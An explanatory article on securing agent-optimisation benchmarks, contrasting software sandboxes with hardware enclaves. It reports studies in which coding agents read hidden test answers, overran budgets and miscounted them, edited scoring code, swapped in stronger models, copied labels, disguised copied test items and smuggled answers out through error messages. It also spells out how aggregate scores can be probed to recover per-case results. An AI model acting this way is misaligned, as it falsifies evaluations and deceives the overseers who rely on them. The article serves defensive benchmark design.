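# Trusted execution environments for agent benchmarks: protecting hidden tests, metering resource use and auditing candidate versions

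## Optimising agents, hidden tests and two meanings of "trusted execution environment"

A language model is almost always used inside a larger program called a harness. The harness supplies the model's instructions, connects it to tools such as a search function or a command line, determines which parts of a long exchange are passed back to the model, and stops the work after some number of steps. A model together with its harness is called an agent. The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so a better harness improves the agent without retraining the model. People have mostly improved harnesses by hand. They run the agent, read the records of its failures, change a prompt or a tool, and run it again. Coding agents, which read, edit and run software, can now attempt this work.

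A benchmark of optimising agents measures how well one AI agent, the optimiser, can improve another, the target agent. The optimiser receives the target agent's code and has to raise the target agent's score on some task, such as answering questions about a collection of documents. The size of the improvement is the optimiser's result. To do this work, the optimiser must be able to read and rewrite code that the benchmark will later execute, and to see scores while it works. If that access extends a little too far, the optimiser can copy the answers to the final test into a prompt, or change the program that computes the score, and the result no longer measures the quality of the target agent.

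In August 2026, the AI data company Scale AI published *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a fully specified benchmark of this kind. It relies on what it calls a trusted execution environment to keep the optimiser within its limits. Hardware engineers have long used that phrase for something else, and the two uses involve opposite assumptions about whom to distrust.

### How a run proceeds

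Each task in HarnessOpt-Bench starts from a seed, a fixed first version of the target agent's harness. Ursekar and colleagues deliberately kept the seeds small and untuned. The seed for OfficeQA, a document-question task, is a Python program of about 130 lines with three tools, a 24-turn loop and a generic system prompt. The suite also includes BrowseComp-Plus (research over a fixed body of text), Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) and GAIA (questions for a general assistant). The GAIA seed is a non-working stub, so the optimiser must first build a working agent.

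The optimiser may add, edit or delete any file in the harness except a few protected paths, as long as the program still starts the same way. It may not change the target agent's language model, the environment in which each case runs, or the verifier, the program that scores each finished attempt between 0 and 1. If it could change the model, the easiest improvement would be to swap in a stronger one, and the result would not measure skill in designing harnesses.

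A run then goes as follows.

1. The pool of candidates contains one member, the seed. A candidate is any saved version of the harness.
2. The optimiser edits the code and commits the new version, which joins the pool.
3. At any point it can ask for an evaluation. It names a candidate from the pool and a set of cases, and the evaluation server runs that candidate on those cases and charges the cost to the optimiser's budget.
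4. The optimiser sees as much of the outcome as the disclosure policy for those cases allows.
5. It repeats these steps in whatever order it likes while the budget lasts.
6. It nominates one candidate from the pool.
7. The server runs the nominated candidate on the test cases, which the optimiser has never seen, and reports the gain over the seed.

The protocol doesn't prescribe a search method. An optimiser may make ten edits between evaluations or measure the same candidate twice to check a surprising score. It may also nominate the seed unchanged, as several optimisers did in the published runs.

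The sixth step is a change from the same group's earlier system. In the *VeRO* experiments (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers generally took the version with the best validation score as the final output. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the optimiser has to choose the final version. Because scores are noisy, the highest-scoring version may not be the best, so the benchmark also tests how well the optimiser judges how far to trust a measurement.

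Much of the protocol's design also comes from VeRO, in which Ursekar and colleagues set out six requirements for comparing optimisers fairly: a snapshot of every version, an enforced budget, control over permissions, reproducible execution, structured records of each run, and the same view of past results for every optimiser. Reproducible execution and structured records are largely matters of good engineering, and an optimiser gains little by resisting them. The budget and permissions are the requirements that need enforcement from outside, because an optimiser that pursues a higher score gains directly by getting round them.

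### Partitions, budget and score

HarnessOpt-Bench divides each task's cases into three non-overlapping sets. The development set is for diagnosis, and the optimiser sees its questions, the outcome of each case and a trace of what the target agent did. The validation set is for choosing among candidates, and the optimiser sees only an overall score. The test set is for the final score, and the optimiser sees nothing from it during the search. Ursekar and colleagues put 20% of the cases in the development set and 40% in each of the others, which for OfficeQA means 49, 98 and 99 cases.

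Two partitions are kept back from close inspection because every use of a score to make a decision weakens it as evidence. Suppose an optimiser writes ten candidates of equal quality and measures each on the validation cases. The scores will differ by chance, the optimiser will pick the highest, and that score will overstate how good the chosen candidate is. Scores on a fresh set of cases, which played no part in the choice, do not have this bias. The set stays fresh only if no information about it reaches the optimiser during the search.

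Evaluations cost money because each one runs a language model many times, and a larger allowance lets an optimiser try more ideas and measure them more precisely. The benchmark therefore fixes a budget. The budget is a list of separate limits, including the number of passes through each partition and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) that the target agent may consume. The search must stay within every limit, so an optimiser cannot trade unused tokens for additional passes. The budget covers the target agent's consumption but not the optimiser's own use of its language model. The gateway, a service through which all model calls pass, records that use, but HarnessOpt-Bench does not cap it.

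A harness's score is an average over cases, which vary in difficulty, and over repeated runs of each case, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. A finite number of runs can only estimate this average. Ursekar and colleagues use three runs of every test case for both the seed and the nominated candidate. They measure each seed's score once and reuse it, so that every optimiser is compared against the same baseline.

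From these two scores comes the benchmark's main measure, the normalised gain:

g = (candidate score − seed score) / (1 − seed score)

The numerator is the improvement, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement, given that no score can exceed 1. A gain of 0 means the nominated candidate scored the same as the seed, a gain of 1 means it got a perfect score, and a negative gain means the optimiser made the agent worse.

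Dividing by the room left for improvement matters when seed scores differ. The OfficeQA seed scores 0.341 and the BrowseComp-Plus seed 0.462, so raising the raw score by 0.10 gives a gain of about 0.15 on OfficeQA and about 0.19 on BrowseComp-Plus. On GAIA, where the seed scores zero, the gain equals the raw score. The formula assumes that a score of 1 is achievable. If a task contains questions with faulty answer keys, the true ceiling is lower and the gain understates what the optimiser achieved. The formula also does not make tasks equally hard, so Ursekar and colleagues advise comparing optimisers within a task before comparing gains across tasks. They treat two gains as indistinguishable if they differ by less than the task's resolution band, an estimate of the noise that remains when the server scores the same candidate twice.

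### A worked example

In a smaller, invented example, a firm has an agent that answers questions about its archive of contracts and reports. The firm has 300 questions with known answers and assigns 100 each to the development, validation and test partitions. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The seed scores 0.40 on the test partition. The budget allows four full passes, or 400 case runs, on each of the development and validation partitions.

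The optimiser can divide those runs freely, since an evaluation may cover any subset of a partition. Suppose it uses one development pass on the seed and finds from the traces that the agent often reads only the first page of a long document. It adds a tool that searches within documents, then tries the new version on 30 of the cases that had failed, which uses 30 runs instead of 100. After further edits it has three candidates, and a validation pass on each gives 0.49, 0.57 and 0.54. The second leads the third only narrowly, so the optimiser uses its last validation pass to measure the second again and gets 0.53. It nominates the second candidate anyway. On the test partition that candidate scores 0.55, so the normalised gain is (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25, or a quarter of the available improvement.

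With this seed, each additional correct test answer adds about 0.017 to the gain, and the worst possible gain is about −0.67. If the optimiser had instead obtained the 100 test answers and stored them in the harness as a lookup table, the score and the gain would both have been close to 1, but the agent would have been no better at answering new questions from the firm's employees.

### The software meaning

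Ursekar and colleagues use "trusted execution environment" to mean ordinary software on machines that the benchmark's operator controls. An evaluation server holds the test cases and their scores. The optimiser works in a sandbox, an isolated space for code that the operator does not trust. Each attempt by a target agent runs without administrative privileges in its own sandbox, which is deleted afterwards. Every call to a language model, from the optimiser or a target agent, goes through the gateway. The gateway checks the requested model against a list of permitted ones and refuses calls that would exceed the budget.

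HarnessOpt-Bench keeps the test cases, the passwords for the model providers and the code that enforces the budget outside the optimiser's sandbox, so even an optimiser that ignores its instructions cannot read or alter them there. In VeRO, by contrast, Ursekar and colleagues blocked access to the test set in the tool through which the optimiser views data. The evaluation boundary separates what the optimiser and its code can reach from what determines the score. In HarnessOpt-Bench, this boundary runs around the sandboxes.

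This design uses no special hardware. Ursekar and colleagues describe no protected region of the processor and no attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the code it is running. The public code of the predecessor, Scale AI's *VeRO*, also suggests this, since its evaluator runs tasks in isolated subprocesses, a standard operating system feature. Anyone who administers the server can read the test cases, edit the verifier or change a recorded score. The design does not try to prevent this because it is meant to serve the operator.

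### The hardware meaning

In hardware security, a trusted execution environment is meant to keep the administrator out. The usual reference is *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology. It defines a trusted execution environment as one that provides some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data while a program is using it, or alter the program itself. Unauthorised parties may include the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that runs virtual machines), the system administrators and the owner of the hardware.

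Encrypting stored or transmitted data does not achieve this, because a conventional program has to decrypt the data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read its memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* outlines the usual remedy, an encryption engine that encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This protects the data even if the operating system is compromised. The protected region, called a hardware enclave, may contain part of a single program, as in Intel's SGX, which appeared in 2015, or a whole virtual machine. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the protection is placed at the hardware level because a breach in any layer of a computer can defeat the security of the layers above it.

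A general reader is likely to meet this sense first. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026), a study of how to explain the technology to non-experts, reproduces definitions from NVIDIA, Forbes and AWS, all of which refer to features of a processor or a protected area of hardware.

The two senses are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The Consortium leaves environments with purely software roots of trust outside its scope, which implies that such environments exist and may be called trusted execution environments. Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, repeat an earlier criticism that the Consortium never formally defines "hardware-based", and that firmware might or might not count. Their own definition requires only some hardware assistance. Ordinary virtual machines also rely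 on the processor to isolate their memory, so hardware support is a poor way to tell the two kinds of environment apart.

The two meanings are better distinguished by who the unauthorised party is. The three properties in the Consortium's definition fit HarnessOpt-Bench quite well, since nobody unauthorised should view the test cases, change the scores or change the verifier. In the benchmark, the unauthorised party is the optimiser, a guest on the operator's machine, and a sandbox protects the host from it. In confidential computing, the unauthorised party is the host, and an enclave protects the guest and its valuable data.

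### Who is distrusted, and by whom

Four parties can damage a benchmark result, and the two arrangements cover different ones.

| Distrusted party | What it might do | Server, gateway and sandboxes | Hardware enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Read the test cases, overspend, alter the verifier, discard the record of failed attempts | Protect the operator and the score | No protection if the enclosed program answers the optimiser's requests too freely |
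| Candidate code | Search for answers or interfere with scoring while the server evaluates it | Protect the server and the other runs, if scoring happens outside the candidate's sandbox | No protection if the candidate runs in the same enclave as the answers |
| Operator of the benchmark | Copy somebody else's private test set or model, run altered code, publish a false score | No protection, since the operator administers all of them | Protects the owners of the data and the model; attestation lets outsiders check which code ran |
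| Model developer | Keep the test questions sent to its model, or serve a different model from the one it names | Little protection, since the developer's own servers produce the answers | Protects the test's owner and the readers of the score, if the model runs inside the enclave |

The optimiser and the candidate have separate rows because they act at different times and in different places. The optimiser in the worked example never enters the sandbox where the server tests its candidate, but it writes the code that runs there, and that code has to receive the test questions during the final evaluation.

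Enclaves do little for the first two rows. Michaud and colleagues note that an enclave cannot protect its data if the program inside it is vulnerable. Suppose the firm in the example moved its evaluation server into an enclave but left in place a function that returns the score of each test case on request. The memory would be encrypted and the attestation valid, but the optimiser could still collect the scores by calling that function. Even a perfect set of sandboxes, meanwhile, gives the firm's customers no reason to believe a score they suspect the firm invented.

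The last two rows matter when the parties to an evaluation want to keep something secret from each other. *Attestable Audits* (2025) covers a case where a model's provider will not hand over the model and an auditor will not hand over the test data. Under its protocol, both load their material into hardware enclaves, together with the audit code. The benchmark runs there, and a signed result goes to a public registry. How well this works depends on how completely the machine's owner is shut out. In the intended design described by *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines, the cloud company supplies and manages resources but is otherwise untrusted. The survey reports that commercial services differ starkly from research proposals in what customers must trust.

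Some settings need protection in both directions. *MiniBox* (Li, McCune and colleagues, USENIX 2014) presents a "two-way sandbox" for this purpose and shows why placing a sandbox inside an enclave is not enough. A program in an enclave must still ask the operating system for services. A hostile operating system can answer a request for memory with an address the program is already using, which makes the program overwrite its own data. *MiniBox* therefore handles such sensitive requests inside the protected region and passes only the harmless ones to the operating system, with checks on the way.

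Metering raises the same problem. When a customer's code runs in an enclave on someone else's machine, the owner cannot see what resources the code uses, and the customer has no reason to trust the owner's figures. *AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) puts both the sandbox and the meter inside the enclave, where neither side can alter the count without the other detecting it. In the paper's tests, the accounting added at most 10% overhead.

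A benchmark doesn't need any of this if its operator owns the test cases, runs the machines and publishes under its own name, as Scale AI does with HarnessOpt-Bench. Readers have to trust that Scale AI ran the evaluations as described, but they can repeat them because Ursekar and colleagues released the seeds, the lists of cases in each partition and the evaluation code.

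## What optimising agents do when limits are only written in the prompt

A benchmark's operator could leave out the server, gateway and sandboxes and tell the optimiser in its prompt what it may not do. Writing such rules takes almost no effort, and the result would be valid if the optimiser followed them. Several research groups have recorded what coding agents do when they can reach the answers or the scoring code and there is only a written rule, or no rule, against using them. The studies vary a good deal in strength, but together they indicate which limits an operator has to enforce.

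### One unrestricted run

In an appendix to VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues describe an experiment in which they removed their own safeguards. The optimiser was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5. Its task was to improve an agent that answers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The researchers gave it a copy of the target agent's code, the evaluation code, the whole dataset of 98 training cases and 100 test cases with their answers, and an unrestricted command line.

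In the prompt, Ursekar and colleagues limited the optimiser to eight evaluations on the training cases and eight on the validation cases. They also told it not to look at test questions or answers, inspect results for individual test cases, edit the evaluation code or change the target agent's model. No software prevented it from doing any of these things.

After the run, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to check each of the optimiser's 258 messages for violations. They gave it a list of permitted and forbidden actions and six worked examples. The list allowed the optimiser to run a candidate on the test cases and read the overall score, but not to print the result of an individual test case. GPT-5.4 flagged ten violations, four for exposing test answers and six for exceeding the budget.

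The optimiser first saw a test answer while it was waiting for an evaluation to finish. To check the dataset's structure, it printed the first test case, which put the question, the options, an explanation and the correct answer into its context (the text the model works from). It later inspected more test questions with their answers. Two of the four flags cover the first command and its output, so the four flags represent at most three separate looks.

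All six budget flags concern a single overrun. The optimiser measured five versions on the training cases and then five more, one of which was a repeat, making ten evaluations in total. It counted nine and wrote that this was "within 8 budget if we count v1 as shared". This is wrong because the count of nine already leaves out the repeat. The other five flags mark later messages, including the final summary, that restate the same count.

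These lapses look more like carelessness and self-justification than a plan to cheat. The judge also checked for stored answers, edits to the evaluation code and manipulated scores, and flagged none. But the exposure matters even if the optimiser never meant to use what it saw, because an optimiser that has read a test answer goes on to write the target agent's prompts, and nobody can establish afterwards whether the answer influenced them.

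The instructions were partly at fault. GPQA Diamond had no validation partition in this experiment, so half of the evaluations that the prompt allowed were impossible. One rule restricted evaluation to the training and validation cases, but the workflow in the same prompt told the optimiser to measure the seed and its best version on the test cases. When the optimiser counted its evaluations, it had already measured the seed and one candidate on the test cases. It concluded that it had evaluations left and set out to measure a second candidate there to see whether it scored higher than the first. A hidden test partition is meant to prevent optimisers from choosing between candidates by their test scores. None of the ten flags concerns this, because the judge's instructions permitted any evaluation that revealed only an overall score.

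Ursekar and colleagues conclude that written restrictions are insufficient even for state-of-the-art coding agents. Their experiment, one run of one 2025 model with one judge, supports the narrower claim that such an agent can break rules it has been given, but does not show how often this happens.

### Agents that can edit the scoring code

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents engage in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. An agent tries to improve a machine-learning model by editing files in a workspace that holds the training script, the evaluation script and the data. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Monitoring software records the agent's edits and logs which files the training script opens. It then compares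 the score reported in the workspace with one computed from a trusted version of the scoring code.

Atinafu and Cohen looked for two kinds of compromise: tampering with the evaluation, and leakage, in which the training script reads test data. They compared four regimes. The table gives the results for a scripted attacker that always tries both kinds of compromise, and for ordinary agents asked only to improve the score.

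| Regime | Code that computes the score | Test data during training | What the scripted attacker achieved | Ordinary runs compromised | Extra running time, ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Agent's editable copy | Readable | Tampering and leakage | 50% | Baseline |
| Evaluation locked | Untouched copy outside the workspace | Readable | Leakage only | 0% | About 25–31% |
| Test data blocked | Agent's editable copy | Blocked | Tampering only | 50% | A few per cent |
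| Both | Untouched copy outside the workspace | Blocked | Neither | 0% | About 25–31% |

The scripted attacker succeeded in every run where a route was open and in none where it was closed. Locking the evaluation did nothing to stop leakage, and blocking access to the test data did nothing to stop tampering, so an operator needs both protections.

The ordinary agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of their runs, although nobody had suggested it. They never tried to read the test data. Both results are hard to apply to the agents that benchmarks measure today, because the study used TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), which are small and dated. The study also counted any change to the evaluation script as attempted tampering, so it included a weak model's clumsy edits as well as deliberate ones. However, reported scores tended to exceed the trusted ones where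 agents could edit the evaluation, which suggests that the edits were more than random damage. The lack of attempts to read the test data is little reassurance, because Sonnet 4.5 printed test answers while waiting for a job to finish.

How much the protections slowed a run depended on the agent's behaviour. With a control agent that made no edits, the full set of protections added only about 2% to the median running time. Ordinary agents triggered more evaluations, and therefore more trusted checks, which accounts for the larger figures in the table. In the open regime, the reported and trusted scores differed in 7 of 120 control runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen, even though the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen therefore treat a mismatch as inconclusive unless the logs also show tampering or leakage.

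Much stronger agents have tampered with evaluation code too. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train a base language model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, for a particular test. In early trials, OpenAI's Codex agent modified the evaluation code to inflate its scores. A Claude agent downloaded a model already trained to follow instructions instead of training the one it was given. The researchers then tightened the prompts and added a language-model judge to audit each run. If the judge found cheating, the run received the original base model's score.

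Violations continued despite the tighter prompts. When Rank and colleagues extended the evaluation to more agents, their audit produced 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score in the study, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model, then submitted a ready-made one, noting the substitution in its code.

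Some violations seem to have been more deliberate than others. GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on the evaluation set, which its publisher had mislabelled as training data. Opus 4.6 once renamed functions in copied test problems, which Rank and colleagues interpret as an attempt to hide the copying. Both kinds of run produce an invalid score, and keeping the test questions out of the agents' reach would have prevented both without anyone having to judge the agents' motives.

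### Visible answers and pressure for a higher score

An optimiser spends its whole run trying to raise a score that it repeatedly sees. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents respond to repeated demands for a higher score. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, contains 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from data-science competitions, using tabular, text or image data. In each task, the agent can see a public evaluation set, including the correct labels, but a second, private set is hidden from it. After every round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

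In a pilot on a single task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each made five attempts to predict a yes-or-no label from census records. In all ten runs, the agent eventually used the public labels as a shortcut. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 first took the shortcut after an average of 1.4 rounds, and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

In the full benchmark, Chen and colleagues ran 13 agents three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. They found exploitation in 403 runs, or 30%. It occurred in every task and involved 12 of the 13 agents. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as 462, but its rates for each model family fit 403.) The count relies on GPT-5.4's judgements. When checked against human annotators on 214 rounds of work, GPT-5.4 missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised 2 false alarms, so the true number is probably somewhat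 higher.

GPT agents exploited the labels in 61.0% of runs and Claude agents in 27.3%, while DeepSeek R1 and the Llama models rarely did so. In 94.1% of the GPT rounds that the judge flagged, the agent copied the labels straight into its predictions, whereas in 70.8% of the flagged Claude rounds it trained on them. Chen and colleagues report a larger gap between public and private scores for the GPT family than for the Claude family. This may be partly because a run stops once the public score is perfect, which leaves the agent less time to make real improvements. Runs stopped for this reason in 93.2% of the GPT runs with exploitation and 66.9% of the Claude ones.

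The gap between an agent's public and private scores is a poor guide to whether it cheated. On a task of locating and identifying characters in Japanese documents, Opus 4.6 converted the public labels into its answers and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. Sonnet 4.6 also copied the labels on a task of rewriting Russian text in a standard form, but it scored 1.00 and 0.97 because ordinary methods already did well there, so a check for large gaps would have missed it.

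More capable agents tended to exploit more often. The rank correlation between an agent's performance on the private sets and its exploitation rate was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. These figures cover only 13 models from four families, so they could reflect differences in how the developers trained their models rather than capability. Still, operators have little reason to expect the problem to fade as optimisers improve.

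Chen and colleagues also varied the user's tone, running four agents on three tasks for each tone (12 runs per tone). The first exploitation came on average in round 19.67 with a friendly user, 4.08 with an insistent one and 12.17 with an abusive one, so harsher language did not always lead to earlier cheating.

In the main experiment, the prompt told agents that the public file contained labels and did not forbid using them. The 30% therefore measures what agents do when they can see the answers and have not been told to avoid them, and it is little evidence of whether they would disobey a rule.

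### How far a written rule helps

The same researchers then added rules to the prompt, again with 12 runs per setting. Under the default prompt, agents exploited the labels in every run. When the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test set "rather than training or tuning data", they did so in 75% of runs. In one of those runs, Opus 4.6 reread the wording, decided not to train on the labels, and copied them into its submission instead. An explicit ban on using the labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced exploitation to 8.3% of runs. Chen and colleagues call this kind of explicit ban a practical defence.

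That is the best evidence for written rules, but 8.3% is only one run out of 12, and its 95% confidence interval extends from below 1% to 38%.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in the data of three artificial prediction tasks. In one task, records from the same source appear in both the training set and the public test set, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. This fails on a hidden set with new sources. Across seven agents and 1,258 runs, judges classified 57.1% of the final submissions as reward hacking. A prompt rule against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the fall came from GPT-5.4, and the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro went up. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

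The results probably differ because the rules required different things. The choice of models does not explain the disagreement, since three of the four agents in Chen and colleagues' test of written rules also took part in BaitBench. Chen and colleagues banned the use of one clearly identified set of labels. Prasad and colleagues asked agents to recognise a statistical flaw in data they were supposed to use, and to give up the score that came with it. The agents seldom failed because they missed the flaw. In the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

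Agents can also lose track of a clear rule. Rank and colleagues had to give some agents a password for OpenAI's models because the evaluation script needed it, and they forbade any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the service to generate training data. About four and a half hours later, after a series of failed attempts, it did so anyway. They think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context, which can hold only a limited amount of text. Optimisation runs are also long, and a server can enforce a limit that is no longer in the optimiser's context.

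A written rule that works most of the time is still inadequate for comparing optimisers. The published results of HarnessOpt-Bench cover 111 scored runs. If one in twelve were invalid, about nine scores would be wrong, and finding them would require an audit of every run. The errors would also bias the comparison, because some models break rules far more often than others and would tend to score higher as a result.

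Later work has begun to combine rules with enforcement. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) uses safeguards prompted by *PostTrainBench*'s findings. The agents cannot alter the final evaluation scripts. The paper's own system can train only the assigned base model, while the agents it is compared with are given that restriction in their prompt.

### Five assets to protect

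The violations point to five things that an operator should place beyond the optimiser's control.

- Test data: the questions and answers of the test partition, and every score computed from them. Agents printed test answers, trained on them and copied them into submissions. Overall test scores need protection as well, since the optimiser in VeRO's unrestricted run set out to compare two candidates by theirs.
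- Scoring code: the verifier, and whatever reports its result. Both weak and strong agents altered evaluation code that they could edit, and scoring with an untouched copy outside the workspace made those edits harmless.
- Budget: the allowance of evaluations and tokens, together with the passwords that give access to paid models. An overrun is worth having when the limit is tight. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues found that 55 of 100 optimiser runs used up the allowance of cases on at least one partition.
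- Model identity: the assurance that the score belongs to the model the benchmark specified. Agents in PostTrainBench replaced the assigned model with a better one, once in early trials and once after the researchers had tightened the rules.
- History: a complete record of every candidate, evaluation and score. The case for protecting it is indirect, in that researchers found most of these violations by reading logs and saved code. The optimiser in VeRO's unrestricted run wrote in its final summary that it had tested the baseline and eight variations, and did not mention that this exceeded its budget. VeRO normally saves each change automatically, so that an auditor need not depend on the optimiser's own account.

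## Keeping the hidden test partition out of reach

In VeRO's unrestricted run, the optimiser could print test answers because they were on the same disk as the code it was editing. Storing the answers elsewhere would have prevented that, but the target agent must still eventually receive the test questions, and the optimiser writes that agent's code. An operator therefore also has to decide what the server reports to the optimiser about each evaluation, and when to run the test.

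### The order of operations

In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues proceed roughly as follows.

1. Before any run, they fix each dataset to an unchangeable version and assign every case to a partition. A script checks the recorded assignment byte for byte.
2. The test cases stay behind the evaluation server. The optimiser's sandbox holds the target agent's code, the task data that the optimiser may see and the results of its evaluations. The optimiser can read the data and results but cannot change them.
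3. The model providers' passwords stay outside the sandbox. So should any password for the dataset's own storage, because an optimiser that found it could download the test cases.
4. During the search, the server applies the disclosure policy: full detail for development cases, one aggregate score for validation cases, and no evaluation at all on the test cases.
5. After the optimiser has nominated a candidate, the server runs that candidate on the test cases.

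In the last step, after the search is over, the server gives the test questions to code that the optimiser wrote. The optimiser can no longer edit the candidate or nominate another, so nothing that happens during the test can guide it. If the server ran the test midway through the search and reported the score, the optimiser could use it to choose between candidates. Even if the server reported nothing, the candidate might save the questions to a file or send them over the network, and the optimiser could read them and adapt the next version.

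This ordering protects a single run, but Ursekar and colleagues ran each optimiser configuration twice on the same test cases, and a published benchmark may reuse its cases for years. If a candidate can save the test questions somewhere that persists after the run, a later optimiser may find them. Deleting each sandbox after use removes anything the candidate saved on the sandbox's disk, but only network restrictions can stop the candidate from sending the questions elsewhere. HarnessOpt-Bench takes its network rules unchanged from the benchmarks it builds on, so the strength of this protection depends on the task.

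### What an aggregate score can reveal

The server returns only average validation results, so that the optimiser can compare candidates without studying individual cases. However, the optimiser chooses which cases to include in each request, so it can obtain an individual result by requesting a single case.

The firm in the earlier example has 100 validation questions and a budget of four passes. An optimiser could send 100 requests of one question each, which would use the same 100 case runs as one full pass but show exactly which questions the candidate had answered correctly. The optimiser could learn more by writing candidates designed to reveal the answers. A candidate that always gives the same stored answer shows whether that answer is right, so three requests are enough to identify the answer to any multiple-choice question with four options.

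With a minimum subset size, this takes more case runs but is still possible. Suppose the firm's server rejects requests for fewer than 20 questions. The optimiser requests a score on questions 1 to 20 and gets 0.55, which means 11 correct answers. It then requests a score on questions 1 to 21. A score of 0.571 means 12 correct answers, so the candidate got question 21 right, while 0.524 means it got question 21 wrong. A language model may answer some of the first 20 questions differently the second time, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a candidate with stored answers will repeat them exactly. In 400 case runs, the optimiser could learn the results of 18 individual questions this way, and a better choice of overlapping subsets might reveal more.

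Fixed subsets are safer. The firm could accept only requests for the whole validation partition, so that the optimiser would receive four scores in total, each with 101 possible values. Together they carry at most about 27 bits of information, as much as 27 yes-or-no answers, whereas 100 single-question requests give 100 bits. The optimiser could still write a candidate that attempts one recognisable question and leaves the others blank, but each such result would use up a quarter of its validation budget.

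The drawback is that the optimiser can no longer check a change cheaply on a few tasks. In a case study in the VeRO paper, Ursekar and colleagues report that one full pass over the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench cost about $180 and that optimisers tried some changes on 16 or 20 tasks first. An operator can allow partial runs on the development partition, where the optimiser sees every outcome anyway, and require complete passes on the validation partition.

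Neither the HarnessOpt-Bench paper nor VeRO's documentation, including the README of its public code, mentions a minimum number of cases per request. HarnessOpt-Bench lets an optimiser request any subset of the development or validation cases, and each VeRO request names a version of the code and a set of samples. The server's code could contain an undocumented check, so anyone reusing either system should test it with a one-case validation request.

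HarnessOpt-Bench caps the number of requests, but the cap is too high to stop an optimiser from requesting validation cases one at a time. The paper gives the cap as 100 per partition where it defines the budget and as 200 where it reports the results. The largest validation partition, OfficeQA's, has 98 cases, fewer than either figure. Ursekar and colleagues found that the median optimiser made only 8 evaluation requests, too few to go through a partition case by case, though some optimisers may have made many more.

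A leak of this kind would do limited harm in HarnessOpt-Bench because the test cases would remain hidden. The optimiser would in effect gain a second development partition, with outcomes but no traces, and its validation scores would become less reliable for choosing a candidate. The extra information would also make comparisons with optimisers that used the validation cases as intended less fair. The harm is greater when the validation cases also supply the final score. VeRO's GAIA task had no test partition, so Ursekar and colleagues used its 87 validation cases as the held-out set.

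### Two containers, with the answers beside the submitted code

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides its system differently. The benchmark asks a coding agent to write a target agent for one of five kinds of task: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming, software repository repairs, and command-line work. The coding agent has 12 hours for each of the first three and 24 hours for each of the other two. The benchmark has a development partition and a test partition, but no validation partition.

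The optimiser works in one container. A separate evaluation container holds the answers to both partitions, relays calls to language models, and runs and grades the programs the optimiser submits. During development, the optimiser can submit a program and see which problems the program solved. To save time, it can request a test on only the first few problems. This reveals nothing extra, since a full test reports the outcome of every problem anyway.

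Lu and colleagues recognise that an optimiser could use such detailed feedback to recover answers by guessing. Every answer in their mathematics task is a whole number from 0 to 999, so an optimiser could in principle try them all. Lu and colleagues restrict which parts of the evaluation service the optimiser may call and check the logs for repeated guesses at the same problem. Any answers recovered this way would belong to the development partition, which the final score does not use.

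In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a caller must supply a secret to evaluate a program on the test partition. The verifier script contains this secret, and the benchmark copies the script into the optimiser's container only after development has ended. HarnessOpt-Bench delays the test until after the nomination for the same reason, but its server starts the test itself, so it doesn't need to put a secret in the optimiser's sandbox. The Meta-Agent Challenge's mechanism is more fragile because a background process that the optimiser had left running could read the secret when the script is copied in. An operator using this design should therefore stop all such processes before copying the script.

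A more serious weakness is where submitted code runs. For the mathematics, science and competitive programming tasks, the service loads the submitted program and executes it inside the evaluation container, which holds the answers. (A separate framework, Harbor, handles execution and grading for the other two.) Lu and colleagues rely on the optimiser being unable to read the evaluation container's files from its own container. That is true of the optimiser's commands, but the program it submits runs inside the evaluation container. They evidently did not assume that reading those files was impossible, since the instructions for their auditing agent, which reviews each finished run, list it as a form of cheating to look for.

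While Lu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex found a way to extract answers in the science task, although nobody had asked it to look for weaknesses. It submitted programs that failed on purpose and put a question's record, including the correct answer, in the error message. The evaluation service sent the complete message back. By repeating this for each question, the optimiser collected all 591 development questions with their answers.

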